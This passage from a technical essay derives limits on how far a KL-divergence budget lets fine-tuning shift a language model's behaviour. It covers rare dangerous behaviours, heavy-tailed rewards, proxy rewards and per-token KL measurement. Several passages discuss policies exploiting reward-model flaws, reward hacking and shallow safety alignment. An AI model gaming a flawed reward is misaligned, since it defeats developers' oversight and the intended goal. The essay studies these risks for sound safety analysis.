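Mroueh also gives this version. When the KL is large, the linear term dominates, so the shift can grow in proportion to the KL rather than to its square root.

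Response length could fail to be sub-Gaussian. Gourgoulias and colleagues give the exponential distribution as an example of this. Suppose the base policy's response lengths for some prompt are exponentially distributed, with a mean and standard deviation of 300 tokens. Tilting this distribution produces another exponential, and multiplying the mean by m gives a KL divergence of m − 1 − log m nats. At 6 nats, the mean can rise by 2,470 tokens. The formula sd(f)·√(2D) would wrongly put the limit at 1,040 tokens, while the sub-gamma formula, with v = 300² and s = 300, gives a valid limit of 2,840.

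Mroueh concludes from this that a base policy whose rewards have heavier upper tails leaves room for gains above the √KL ceiling. For a developer who wants to contain some feature, this means that the feature can also rise above the ceiling if its upper tail is heavy enough.

#### Features with a known maximum

If the feature is never more than b above its mean, its variance and b are enough for a limit. The function (exp(x) − 1 − x)/x² increases with x, so exp(c·(f − mean f)) is at most

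1 + c·(f − mean f) + (f − mean f)²·(exp(cb) − 1 − cb)/b².

Averaging under P removes the middle term and turns the square into the variance. It follows that

log M(c) ≤ Var(f)·(exp(cb) − 1 − cb)/b² ≤ Var(f)·c² / (2(1 − cb/3)) for cb < 3.

This is the sub-gamma condition with scale b/3, so

shift ≤ √(2·Var(f)·D) + bD/3.

The extra term is Lam's correction at its largest possible size, since κ₃ cannot exceed b·Var(f). Adding it turns his small-budget approximation into a limit that holds at every budget. For agreement at 30%, b is 0.7 and the limit at 0.02 nats is 0.096, while the exact maximum shift is 0.094. For the grader's scores at the same budget, b is 3 for an increase and the limit is 0.22 points, less than a quarter of Hoeffding's limit. For a decrease, the limit is 0.25 points, because the lowest score is 7 below the mean and b is therefore 7.

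Gourgoulias and colleagues use Bennett's inequality, which is sharper but has no closed formula, so finding c takes a small numerical search. In their test with a normal distribution cut off at −1 and 1, Hoeffding's version was adequate only for small KLs, while Bennett's stayed close to the exact limit for larger ones. They also found that reducing a large KL hardly changed the limit, because the worst case was already near the feature's maximum.

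#### Using the moved policy's tails

All of these limits use the feature's spread under P. Mroueh shows that its spread under Q can also bound the shift. If the feature is also sub-Gaussian under Q, with proxy variance σ_Q², the shift is at most √(2σ_Q²·KL(P‖Q)), with the KL in the opposite direction. For example, if training raises the mean of a normal feature by one standard deviation and halves its spread, the usual limit is 1.28 standard deviations and the reversed one is 1.18. Mroueh's more general theorem interpolates between the two with Rényi divergences, a family that includes KL. The improvement matters most when training makes behaviour more uniform, but a developer needs samples from Q to use it, and could measure the shift directly with those samples.

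### Best-of-n as a test case

Best-of-n lets us compare the limits with known shifts. We use the reward quantile U from the previous section as the feature. If rewards are continuous, U is uniform between 0 and 1 under the base policy, with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.289. A uniform feature's proxy variance equals its variance, so sd(f)·√(2D) is a valid limit at every budget.

The likelihood ratio of best-of-n is n·Uⁿ⁻¹. The average of log U under the moved policy is −1/n, so the KL is log n − (n − 1)/n. Mroueh proves that this formula is exact when the reward is continuous and no two responses share a reward. The average quantile of the winner is n/(n + 1). Mroueh also shows that χ² for best-of-n is (n − 1)²/(2n − 1) under the same conditions.

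| n | KL (nats) | Rise in average quantile | Largest possible rise at this KL | sd(f)·√(2D) | sd(f)·√χ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.193 | 0.167 | 0.176 | 0.179 | 0.167 |
| 4 | 0.636 | 0.300 | 0.304 | 0.326 | 0.327 |
| 16 | 1.835 | 0.441 | 0.441 | 0.553 | 0.778 |

For n = 2, the likelihood ratio is 2U, which is linear in U, so best-of-2 reaches the Cauchy–Schwarz limit exactly. Other policies with the same KL can shift the behaviour slightly further because their χ² is higher.

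At n = 16 the ceiling is 0.553, although the average quantile cannot rise by more than 0.5. The rise under best-of-16 matches the largest rise possible at the same KL divergence to three decimal places. The ceiling is loose because it does not account for the quantile's maximum.

How close the shift comes to the ceiling depends on the choice of feature as much as on the policy. If the reward is normally distributed and we use its value instead of its quantile, best-of-16 raises the average by 1.77 standard deviations, and the ceiling is 1.92. The ceiling is therefore 8% above the actual shift for the value, compared with 25% for the quantile, even though the policy and the KL are the same.

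### Several features on one budget

A policy has only one KL from the base, however many features a developer tracks. Let Δ be the list of shifts and Σ the covariance matrix of the features under P. Applying Cauchy–Schwarz to the weighted sum of features with weights Σ⁻¹Δ gives

ΔᵀΣ⁻¹Δ ≤ χ².

For uncorrelated features, the left side is the sum of the squared shifts, with each shift measured in standard deviations. If the features are jointly normal, the same argument with the sub-Gaussian limit replaces χ² with 2D at every budget.

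When features are correlated, some combinations of shifts take more KL divergence than others. Suppose length and the number of headers are roughly normal and have a correlation of 0.8 within a prompt. Raising average length by one standard deviation takes at least 0.5 nats if the average number of headers can change too, and at that minimum the number of headers rises by 0.8 standard deviations. Keeping the average number of headers unchanged raises the minimum to 1.39 nats. Raising both averages by one standard deviation takes 0.56 nats, but raising length and lowering the number of headers by one standard deviation each takes 5 nats.

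The two-feature case also answers a question about imperfect rewards. Laidlaw and colleagues consider a proxy reward, which training optimises, and a true reward, which the designer cares about and cannot measure. If their correlation under the base policy is ρ, and gains are in standard deviations, their theorem is

true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − ρ²)·χ²)) / ρ.

This puts a floor under the true reward, whereas the earlier limits were ceilings. It follows from the two-feature inequality after discarding one term. Keeping that term gives a slightly better floor:

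true gain ≥ ρ·(proxy gain) − √((1 − ρ²)·(χ² − (proxy gain)²)).

With ρ = 0.9, χ² = 1 and a proxy gain of 0.9, the theorem guarantees a true gain of at least 0.52, and the full inequality guarantees at least 0.62. Both lower bounds are positive exactly when the proxy gain exceeds √((1 − ρ²)·χ²).

Gans's three-response example from the previous section, where the reward has a correlation of 0.88 with acceptability, shows how informative that condition can be. At a pressure of 28.5, where acceptability peaks, the reward has risen by 0.95 standard deviations and the condition requires 0.46. At a pressure of 121, where acceptability has fallen back to its starting value, the reward has risen by 1.06 standard deviations, which is also what the condition requires. The guarantee therefore stops holding at exactly the pressure where the improvement disappears. With thousands of possible responses,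 it would usually stop holding at a lower pressure, because much of χ² would come from changes unrelated to either reward.

Mroueh's result for imperfect proxies only limits the true gain from above, so it does not rule out a loss. If the proxy never differs from the true reward by more than ε, best-of-n can raise the true reward by at most the upper bound on the proxy's gain plus 2ε times the total variation between the best-of-n and base policies. Total variation is the largest difference in the probability that the two policies assign to any event. It is at most 0.25 for n = 2 and 0.78 for n = 16.

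Laidlaw and colleagues conclude that developers should penalise χ² instead of KL. The KL penalty on a response grows with log L, while the χ² penalty grows with L, so the χ² penalty is much larger for responses that the base policy would almost never give. They tested this in RLHF with a large reward model as the true reward and a smaller one as the proxy. With the best penalty weight for each method, the median true reward over five runs was 16.94 with the χ² penalty and 16.81 with the KL penalty. The base policy scored 16.37, and training without a penalty lowered the score to 9.16. The difference of 0.13 between the two penalties' scores is only about half the standard deviation across the KL runs (0.27), although the χ² runs varied less, with a standard deviation of 0.07.

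### When a cap on KL limits nothing

The KL-based limits all require M(c) to be finite for some positive c. If M(c) is infinite for every positive c, the feature is heavy-tailed, and even a tiny KL divergence allows an arbitrarily large shift, as Kwa and colleagues showed.

Their construction picks a high threshold t and raises the probability of exceeding it to k/t, for some constant k, without changing the relative probabilities above or below the threshold. Each response above t is worth at least t, so the average rises by about k or more. If p is the base probability of exceeding t, the KL is roughly

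(k/t)·log(k/(tp)).

With an exponential tail, log(1/p) grows in proportion to t, and the required KL divergence levels off at a positive value. With any heavier tail, log(1/p) grows more slowly than t, and the required KL divergence shrinks towards zero as the threshold rises.

For example, a feature that is never below 1 and exceeds any larger value t with probability 1/t³ has a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.87. Each policy in the table raises the mean by 10, or 11.5 standard deviations.

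| Threshold | Base probability of exceeding it | New probability | KL (nats) | χ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁻⁶ | 6.7% | 0.68 | 4,500 |
| 10,000 | 10⁻¹² | 0.067% | 0.013 | 440,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.00067% | 0.00019 | 44 million |

The KL falls towards zero while χ² grows very large. This feature has finite variance, so the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality still holds, and a cap on χ² would have ruled out all three policies. If the variance were infinite, a cap on χ² would not limit the shift either.

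Kwa and colleagues also prove the converse. For a light-tailed feature, a bounded KL implies a bounded average, and the shift goes to zero as the KL does. The bound on the average follows from the inequality shift ≤ (D + log M(c))/c, which needs only one c with a finite M(c).

A language model with a finite context window has finitely many possible responses, so every feature has a maximum and, strictly speaking, none is heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge this and treat a reward as effectively heavy-tailed if it takes large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution describes it well. The limit for features with a known maximum, √(2·Var(f)·D) + bD/3, shows that a KL budget gives little protection whenever b·D is large compared with the shift a developer could tolerate.

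Suppose a reward is normal with standard deviation 1, except that one response in a billion exploits a flaw in the reward model and scores 1,000. The exploit adds only 0.001 to the variance. Raising its probability to 1% takes a KL divergence of 0.15 nats and raises the average reward by 10 standard deviations, but the small-move ceiling is only 0.55. With b = 1,000, the valid limit is about 51, which is too loose to be much use.

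Such a policy exists, but training may not find it. Reinforcement learning learns from sampled responses, and it will not sample a one-in-a-billion response unless training on more common responses gradually makes that response more likely. Kwa and colleagues note that their low-KL policies are one of many families of high-reward policies, and that the outcome depends on training dynamics. However, they expect that under a fixed KL cap, a policy will gain more reward by making its rare exploits more extreme and letting the quality of its other responses decline.

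To see whether real rewards have heavy tails, they examined two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model and Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and also used Starling to score 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model. The smaller model's rewards looked roughly normally distributed, as did Starling's on the Llama responses. Starling's rewards on random tokens were harder to classify, but random tokens are a poor substitute for samples from a base policy.

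They then searched for high-scoring sequences with an optimiser originally designed to find jailbreaks. The best result was so improbable under the Llama model that producing it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and raise the average reward by only 0.026. This is the opposite of the heavy-tailed case, in which a policy can reach an enormous reward with a small KL divergence.

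The evidence is reassuring about ordinary responses but weak on rare exploits. A sample of 16,000 responses has about a 1 in 60,000 chance of containing the one-in-a-billion exploit above. The optimiser's search was more targeted than random sampling, but it covered only part of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences, and Kwa and colleagues say they cannot exclude heavier tails in the rest. Both models are also small and date from 2024 or earlier.

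Clipping the reward at some maximum guarantees a finite b and so restores a limit on the shift, but it can also distort the goal. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, whose profits really are heavy-tailed. If the reward no longer reflected enormous losses, the agent would have no reason to avoid them. Clipping a feature that a developer only monitors doesn't have this side effect. The developer can also count the responses that exceed a threshold. This gives a 0-or-1 feature, and KL always limits how far its rate can shift.

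## Yes-or-no behaviours: Pinsker's inequality and the exact limit

Most features that developers track for safety are yes-or-no, such as whether a response endorses a false belief or whether a coding agent deletes a file it should have kept. The distribution of such a feature under the base policy has only one parameter, the base rate p. There is no tail to estimate, so we can compute exactly how far the rate can move for a given KL divergence.

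### The exact limit

Let q be the rate under the moved policy. The KL between the two policies splits into three parts:

KL(Q‖P) = kl(q‖p) + q·K₁ + (1 − q)·K₀.

K₁ is the KL between the two policies' distributions over responses that show the behaviour, and K₀ is the same for responses that don't. The first part is the KL between two biased coins,

kl(q‖p) = q·ln(q/p) + (1 − q)·ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

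Neither K₁ nor K₀ can be negative, so a rate can move from p to q only if

kl(q‖p) ≤ D.

Sorting responses into two groups cannot raise the KL, by the data-processing inequality, so kl(q‖p) ≤ D. Because kl(q‖p) grows as q moves away from p, the highest possible rate is the q above p at which kl(q‖p) = D. No simple formula gives that q, but bisection finds it in a few lines of code. Gerchinovitz, Ménard and Stoltz (2017), in *Fano's inequality for random variables*, call this the best general upper bound but consider it "unreadable" and prefer looser bounds with explicit formulas.

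A policy reaches the limit when K₁ and K₀ are both zero. It then multiplies the probability of every response that shows the behaviour by q/p and that of every other response by (1 − q)/(1 − p). Berend, Harremoës and Kontorovich (2012), in *Minimum KL-divergence on complements of L_1 balls*, prove that any other policy with the same rate of the behaviour has a higher KL divergence from the base policy, and that the excess is exactly its KL divergence from this one. Someone reading this policy's responses one at a time would find nothing new in them, since only the proportion that show the behaviour has changed.

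This policy is Lam's worst-case tilt, with the behaviour as the feature. Best-of-n also produces it if the reward is 1 for the behaviour and 0 otherwise, and ties are broken at random. The behaviour's rate is then 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The two-outcome counterexample of Beirami and colleagues is the case p = ½, and their formula for its true KL equals kl(1 − 2⁻ⁿ‖½). For a behaviour with a base rate of 0.1%, best-of-1,000 gives a rate of 63% at a KL of 3.7 nats, while the usual best-of-n formula gives a KL of 5.9 nats.

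The limit also covers scores between 0 and 1, such as a grader's estimate of how harmful a response is. Gerchinovitz and colleagues show this by converting the score into a yes-or-no outcome. They draw a random number between 0 and 1 and record a yes if it falls below the score. The rate of yeses equals the average score, and the extra randomness adds no KL because it is the same under both policies. For the earlier grader, who scores responses from 0 to 10 with an average of 7, a KL divergence of at most 0.02 nats limits the increase to 0.89 points. The limit based on the grader's standard deviation was 0.22 points, so knowing the variance of a graded score is useful for getting a tighter limit.

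### Pinsker's inequality

Pinsker's inequality is a looser limit that holds for every base rate. Its proof starts by writing the cost of a move as an integral over the rates along the way:

kl(q‖p) = ∫ (q − t)/(t(1 − t)) dt, for t from p to q.

The denominator t(1 − t) is the variance of a yes-or-no feature with rate t, which is never more than ¼. Replacing it with ¼ makes the integral smaller and gives kl(q‖p) ≥ 2(q − p)². Since kl(q‖p) ≤ D, it follows that

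|q − p| ≤ √(D/2).

The argument applies to every yes-or-no behaviour at once, so √(D/2) also limits the total variation between the policies. (The name is generous to Pinsker. Canonne (2022), in *A short note on an inequality between KL and TV*, notes that his version was weaker, and Berend and colleagues credit the explicit modern form to Csiszár and Kullback in 1967.)

For a feature that stays between a and b, rescaling to the interval from 0 to 1 gives

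|shift| ≤ (b − a)·√(D/2).

This is Hoeffding's bound from the previous section, which is the sub-Gaussian bound with the largest proxy variance that the range allows. Mroueh considers the version for bounded rewards unrealistic because most reward models end in a linear layer whose output has no maximum. This objection doesn't apply to yes-or-no features, since they are always 0 or 1.

Pinsker's inequality is nearly exact when the base rate is one half. With a budget of 0.02 nats, it allows a rate of 50% to rise to 60%, and the exact limit is 59.97%. With 0.1 nats, Pinsker gives 72.4% and the exact limit is 72.0%. In the running example of 30% agreement and 0.02 nats, Pinsker gives 40% and the exact limit is 39.4%. The inequality is much looser for rare behaviours, because their variance is far below ¼. At a base rate of 0.1%, a small shift requires about 250 times the minimum KL given by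 Pinsker's inequality.

### Large budgets

Pinsker's bound, √(D/2), reaches 1 at 2 nats. No probability can change by more than 1, so the bound is useless from there on. For a particular behaviour it becomes useless sooner. With a base rate of 30%, for example, it allows a rate of 100% from 0.98 nats, although reaching 100% actually takes 1.20 nats.

Bretagnolle and Huber published a limit in 1978 that stays below 1 at every budget:

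total variation ≤ √(1 − e^(−D)).

Canonne gives a short proof. If we pick the larger of P and Q for each response, these values sum to 1 + TV, where TV is the total variation, and the smaller values sum to 1 − TV. By Cauchy–Schwarz, the product of the two sums is at least the square of Σ√(P·Q). This sum is the average of √(P/Q) under Q, which is at least e^(−D/2) because the average of an exponential is at least the exponential of the average. Therefore 1 − TV² ≥ e^(−D).

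For small budgets this limit is looser than Pinsker's, by a factor of at most √2. The two cross at about 1.6 nats, and *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024) also uses this threshold. Gerchinovitz and colleagues prove another version, 1 − 0.69·e^(−D), which is tighter than the square-root version when D exceeds about 0.2 nats and tighter than Pinsker's when D exceeds about 1.3 nats.

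Koolen (2020), in *On the Tightness of Pinsker's Bound*, looks for the tightest limit on total variation that depends on KL alone. Raising a behaviour's probability from e^(−D) to 1 takes a KL divergence of exactly D nats, so no such limit can be below 1 − e^(−D). At 2 nats this floor is 0.865, and the exact curve that Berend and colleagues print gives the same value to three decimals. The square-root version gives 0.930 and the version by Gerchinovitz and colleagues gives 0.906.

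At the 6 nats that Ziegler and colleagues set as a target, these limits are all above 0.997, so they hardly constrain a rate. They are more useful for working out how many responses an auditor needs to tell two policies apart. The KL between batches of n independent responses is n times the KL for one, so even a small change has a large total KL over a long audit. Suppose the policies differ by 0.02 nats per response and the auditor wants to be right 99% of the time whichever policy is running. The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality shows that the auditor needs at least 162 responses. Pinsker's inequality gives a minimum of only 97, and for these policies it can never give more than 100, however small a chance of error the auditor demands.

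### A behaviour with a base rate of 0.1%

Suppose the base policy shows some dangerous behaviour in one response out of 1,000, and training spends 0.1 nats. The exact worst-case rate is about 3.7%, because

0.0375·ln(37.5) + 0.9625·ln(0.9625/0.999) ≈ 0.100.

Pinsker's inequality gives 22.5%, six times the highest rate a policy can reach. The Bernstein-type bound from the previous section, √(2·Var(f)·D) + bD/3, gives 4.8%. The small-move formula, sd(f)·√(2D), gives 1.5%, which is less than half the highest reachable rate, so it is not an upper bound.

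The formula goes wrong because it holds the variance at its base value. In the integral above, each step adds KL in inverse proportion to the variance at the rate reached so far. As the rate rises from 0.1% to 3.7%, the variance grows from 0.001 to 0.036, so the later steps add far less KL than the formula assumes.

How badly it fails depends on the ratio of the budget to the base rate. As long as both rates are small, multiplying the base rate by x costs about

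p·(x·ln x − x + 1) nats,

so D/p alone determines the largest multiple.

| Budget divided by base rate | Largest multiple of the base rate | Multiple from sd(f)·√(2D) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.48 | 1.45 |
| 1 | 2.72 | 2.41 |
| 10 | 8.2 | 5.5 |
| 100 | 38 | 15 |

A budget equal to the base rate lets the rate grow by a factor of e, and the formula underestimates that shift by 18%. A budget of only 0.001 nats can therefore raise this behaviour's rate from 0.1% to 0.27%. The formula is accurate only when D is small compared with p, and few training runs keep D that small when the behaviour is this rare.

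For shifts in the other direction, sd(f)·√(2D) is a valid limit on a decrease in a rare behaviour or an increase in a very common one. This is because moving a rate away from 50% takes more KL divergence than the constant-variance formula implies, a fact that Berend and colleagues' proof relies on.

These are all worst cases, and a reward model that scores the behaviour only slightly higher produces a much smaller change. Suppose its scores are normally distributed with standard deviation 1, and responses with the behaviour score half a point higher on average. Reaching a KL divergence of 0.1 nats then takes a pressure of about 0.45, which multiplies the odds of the behaviour by 1.25. The predicted rate rises from 0.1% to 0.125%, which is one-thirtieth of the worst-case rate, because the reward's correlation with the behaviour is only 0.016.

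Distributionally robust optimisation uses the same limit in reverse. To keep a failure below a tolerated rate in the worst case, engineers enforce a stricter rate under the reference distribution. *On the risk levels of distributionally robust chance constrained problems* (2024) calls this stricter rate the "perturbed risk level". For example, to keep a behaviour below 5% after any shift of 0.1 nats, the base rate has to be below 0.27%.

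### The cost of certainty

When q = 1, kl(q‖p) equals −ln p, so a KL divergence of −ln p nats from the base policy is enough to make a behaviour certain. For p = 0.001, this is 6.9 nats. The base policy restricted to responses that show the behaviour has exactly this divergence. It can be sampled by drawing responses from the base policy and discarding those that don't show the behaviour, which for p = 0.001 takes 1,000 draws on average for each response kept.

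The KL divergence needed to make a behaviour certain rises by only 2.3 nats for every tenfold drop in its base rate. With 6 nats, a policy can show in every response any behaviour that the base policy shows at least once in 403 responses. With the 10 nats that Ziegler and colleagues allowed for positive sentiment, it can do the same for any behaviour with a base rate above one in 22,000.

Below the cost of certainty, a simple pair of limits brackets the worst-case rate. Gerchinovitz and colleagues show that it lies between

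D/ln(1/p) and (D + ln(2 − p))/ln(1/p).

The upper limit follows from the formula for kl(q‖p), because the terms other than q·ln(1/p) sum to at least −ln(2 − p). With p = 0.001 and a budget of D = 3 nats, the lower and upper limits are 43.4% and 53.5%, and the exact worst case is 53.4%. Roughly, each response that shows the behaviour uses ln(1/p) nats, so the budget allows the behaviour in a fraction D/ln(1/p) of responses.

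A low base rate therefore gives only logarithmic protection. At a budget of 1 nat, a behaviour with a base rate of one in 1,000 can reach 22%, and a behaviour a million times rarer can still reach 5.9%.

Removing a rare behaviour takes far less KL divergence than making it common. Reducing its rate from p to zero requires −ln(1 − p), which is close to p when p is small. If the base policy warns users about a drug interaction in 1% of its responses to some prompt, training can eliminate the warning with a KL divergence of about 0.01 nats. A KL limit of any ordinary size therefore doesn't protect a good behaviour that is already rare.

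### Behaviours too rare to measure

If a developer samples 1,000 responses to a prompt and none has the behaviour, they can be 95% confident that p is below about 3/1,000. Unless the sampling settings cut off unlikely tokens, p is almost never exactly zero, because the model's output layer gives every token some probability. The worst-case rate rises with p, so putting the upper limit of 3/1,000 into kl(q‖p) ≤ D gives a valid bound at the same confidence.

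With 1,000 clean samples and a KL budget of 0.1 nats, the bound is 5.2%. Ten thousand clean samples lower it to 2.8%, and a million lower it to 1.3%, so a thousandfold increase in sampling improves the bound by a factor of about four. Reducing the KL budget is more effective. With 1,000 samples, a tenfold cut to 0.01 nats also lowers the bound to about 1.3%.

For larger KL budgets, the clean sample may not even rule out a rate of 100%. To rule that out after a move of 6 nats, a developer needs about 1,200 samples from the base policy without the behaviour, and after 10 nats about 66,000. These counts are for one prompt, and the behaviour's base rate may be quite different on another.

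### Pinsker's inequality with the base rate

Ordentlich and Weinberger (2005) improved Pinsker's inequality by letting its constant depend on the base rate:

|q − p| ≤ √(D/φ(p)), where φ(p) = ln((1 − p)/p)/(1 − 2p).

The constant φ is 2 at p = ½, which gives Pinsker's inequality, and grows as p approaches 0 or 1. Gerchinovitz and colleagues prove the result by dividing kl(q‖p) by (q − p)² and finding the q that minimises the ratio. The ratio is convex in q, and by symmetry its minimum is at q = 1 − p, where it equals φ(p), so no larger constant works for every q.

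The proof also shows that the refinement is weak for small moves. From a base rate of 0.1%, it is exact for a rise to 99.9%, but the correct constant for small moves is about 500, while φ is only 6.9. As used in the previous section, φ corresponds to the smallest proxy variance that a yes-or-no feature with base rate p can have. At p = 0.001 this proxy variance is 0.072, which is 72 times the feature's ordinary variance.

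The table gives the worst-case rate according to each formula when the base rate is 0.1%.

| Formula | 0.1 nats | 1 nat | 3 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact limit | 3.7% | 22.1% | 53.4% |
| Bernstein-type | 4.8% | 37.9% | over 100% |
| (D + ln(2 − p))/ln(1/p) | 11.5% | 24.5% | 53.5% |
| Ordentlich and Weinberger | 12.1% | 38.1% | 65.9% |
| Pinsker | 22.5% | 70.8% | over 100% |
| Bretagnolle–Huber, square-root version | 30.9% | 79.6% | 97.6% |
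| sd(f)·√(2D), not a bound | 1.5% | 4.6% | 7.8% |

At each of these budgets, some other simple formula is better than Ordentlich and Weinberger's. Theirs is more useful in proofs, where one expression has to cover every budget.

Their result also gives a limit on total variation, but it rarely helps with language models. *Concentration of Measure Inequalities in Information Theory, Communications and Coding* (2012) points out that the improvement over Pinsker is larger when the distribution is less balanced, that is, when no event has a probability close to one half. Free-form text is almost perfectly balanced. A result of Berend and colleagues implies that if the most likely response has a probability of 1%, some set of responses has a probability between 50% and 50.5%. A developer who wants a better limit than Pinsker's therefore has to name the behaviour and estimate its base rate.

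If the base rate p is known, the exact limit is always the best choice. The other formulas are for quick estimates or for when p is unknown.

| Base rate | Budget | Limit to use | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Any | Solve kl(q‖p) = D for q | Exact |
| Unknown | Below 1.3 nats | Shift ≤ √(D/2) | Nearly exact if p is close to 50%, very loose if p is small |
| Unknown | Above 1.3 nats | Shift ≤ 1 − 0.69·e^(−D) | Close to 1, so seldom informative |
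| 30% to 70% | Up to 0.1 nats | Shift ≤ √(D/2) | At most about a fifth too high |
| Below 5%, rate rising | Up to about 0.3 nats | Shift ≤ sd(f)·√(2D) + D/3 | Within about 10% while D is below 10p, looser beyond |
| Below 5%, rate rising | From 0.3 nats to −ln p | Rate ≤ (D + ln 2)/ln(1/p) | Improves as D grows |
| Below 50%, rate falling | Below −ln(1 − p) | Shift ≤ sd(f)·√(2D) | Good for small moves; from −ln(1 − p) nats the rate can reach zero |
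| No cases in N samples | Any | Exact limit with p = 3/N | Valid with 95% confidence |
| Any | −ln p or more | None | The rate can reach 100% |

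## Which KL is counted: tokens, prompts, updates and estimates

The limits in the previous sections assume that D is known, where D is the KL divergence from the base policy over whole responses to one prompt. The figure in a training log may instead be per token, averaged over prompts, or measured from the policy at the previous update, and it is nearly always estimated from samples. Any of these differences can make the value used in a bound too small by a factor of ten or more.

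### From tokens to responses

Since token probabilities multiply, log(Q/P) for a response is the sum of the log ratios of its tokens. Averaging this sum under Q gives the chain rule, which *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) writes out for language models:

D = average under Q of Σₜ KL(Q's next-token distribution ‖ P's next-token distribution),

where t runs over the positions in the response and both models see the same text so far.

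An average of 0.01 nats per token adds up to 5 nats over a response of 500 tokens. That is about four times the KL needed to raise an agreement rate from 30% to 100%. Someone who mistook the 0.01 for the KL of the whole response would conclude that the rate could rise to at most 36.6%.

If responses vary in length, the conversion depends on how the developer averaged. Suppose half of the responses have 100 tokens at 0.05 nats each, and the other half have 900 tokens at 0.005 nats each. The totals are 5 and 4.5 nats per response, so D is 4.75 nats. Dividing the total KL by the total number of tokens gives 0.0095 nats per token, and multiplying by the mean length of 500 recovers 4.75. Averaging within each response and then across responses gives 0.0275 nats per token, which multiplies to 13.75 nats, almost three times too much.

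The chain rule also gives tighter limits for features that depend only on the start of a response. For example, if the first five tokens settle whether a response opens with an apology, only the KL of those five tokens limits how far the rate of opening apologies can move. At 0.01 nats per token, that KL is 0.05 nats, however long the rest of the response is.

### Where in a response the KL falls

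The KL may be very uneven across token positions. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) compared the safety-trained versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B with the pretrained versions. They had a jailbroken GPT-3.5-Turbo write a harmful answer to each of 330 harmful requests, then computed the KL between the two versions' next-token distributions at every position in these answers. It was much higher at the first few tokens than at later ones, and they concluded that most of the KL from safety training was concentrated there.

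Changing a few tokens can change the whole response. Llama's safety-trained version began 96.1% of its responses to these requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Forcing the pretrained version to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot" reduced the share of harmful responses from 68.6% to 2.1%, with no change to the model's weights.

However, the KLs in this measurement do not add up to D, because the chain rule applies to text sampled from Q, and the safety-trained models would almost never write the harmful answers that the researchers supplied. The later tokens of the models' own refusals could have higher or lower KLs than those measured. One refusal quoted in the paper is 325 tokens long, and a KL of only 0.02 nats on each token after the fifth would add 6.4 nats.

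*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) offers an explanation for the early concentration. Language models tend to continue a response the way it began, and the paper proves that when they do, changing the weights has little effect on next-token probabilities late in the response. Gradient descent therefore learns mostly from the early tokens that start a refusal.

Other methods distribute KL across positions differently. In *ShallowDefend* (2026), the model assesses the request, then writes a decision token that determines how it responds. Its KL from the unaligned model is spread over the assessment, peaks near the decision token and then fades. *Inference-time Alignment in Continuous Space* (2025) adjusts responses while the model is running, and the resulting KL is roughly even across positions. The KL at a position can also depend partly on which token appears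 there. To separate the effects of token and position, *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) takes a token's average KL and subtracts the average for the positions where that token appears.

Reinforcement learning on mathematics problems can leave most token positions almost unchanged. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) compared a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model before and after training with two different recipes. More than 83% of positions showed almost no divergence under one recipe, which had no KL penalty, and more than 98% under the other. These values are Jensen–Shannon divergences, which cannot exceed 0.69 nats, so they cannot be summed to give D. Even a small share of positions can add up. In a 5,000-token solution, the remaining 2% is 100 tokens, which would total 10 nats at 0.1 nats each.

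### Averages over prompts

Let D_x be the KL on prompt x, and suppose the feature is sub-Gaussian there with proxy variance σ_x². The shift on that prompt is then at most σ_x·√(2D_x). Averaging over prompts and applying Cauchy–Schwarz gives

|average shift| ≤ √(2 × average of σ_x² × average of D_x).

As with the covariance earlier, the possible shift depends only on variation within each prompt. Suppose response length is normally distributed on every prompt with a standard deviation of 50 tokens, and the mean length varies across prompts with a standard deviation of 200. An average KL of 0.02 nats can then raise the average length by at most 10 tokens. Pooling all the responses would give a standard deviation of 206 tokens and a limit of 41, which is too high.

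Pooling prompts also gives a valid but loose limit for yes-or-no features. If the model agrees with the user 5% of the time on half of the prompts and 95% on the rest, the pooled rate is 50%. For an average KL of 0.02 nats, the exact limit from the previous section allows this rate to rise to 60%. The largest possible increase comes from multiplying the odds of agreement by the same factor on every prompt, which raises the overall rate to only 54.5%.

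All of these limits apply to the average over prompts, so the policy can change greatly on a few prompts while the average stays small. An average of 0.01 nats allows 10 nats on one prompt in 1,000 if the policy is unchanged on the other 999. On that prompt, any behaviour with a base rate above one in 22,000 can become certain. The overall rate of the behaviour would rise by at most 0.1 percentage points, so the averaged bound would still hold.

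The average limits how common such prompts can be. If the average is 0.01 nats, at most 1% of prompts can have a KL of 1 nat or more, and at most 0.1% can have 10 nats or more. But the developer has to measure the average on a sample of prompts. If one prompt in 1,000 is of a certain kind, a random sample of 300 has a 74% chance of including none of them, and the measured average is then zero.

#### Prompts outside the measured set

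Deployment may also involve a different mix of prompts. If no prompt is more than 20 times as common in deployment as in the measured distribution, the average KL in deployment is at most 20 times the measured average. The measurement places no limit on the KL for prompts that never occur in the measured distribution.

This matters because training can move a policy much further on some kinds of prompt than on others. The reasoning model in *SAVeR²* (2026) has a high KL from its base throughout its responses to safety prompts but a very low one on general prompts. The paper takes this as a sign that the method leaves general ability intact. But a KL measured on the general prompts would give almost no information about how far the model's behaviour had moved on harmful requests.

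Training can also change the policy on prompts it leaves out. In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) trained a transformer with about 100,000 parameters on 64 multiplication problems. Each problem had 100 possible answers, so they could compute every probability exactly. A faulty checker rewarded the correct answer and one particular wrong answer on each problem. The ideal tilt would leave the odds between these two answers unchanged, since their rewards are equal. Before training, 12.8% of the answers the checker accepted were wrong. After training, the share was 2.5% when each problem had its own accepted wrong answer, and 16.0% when all 64 problems shared one.

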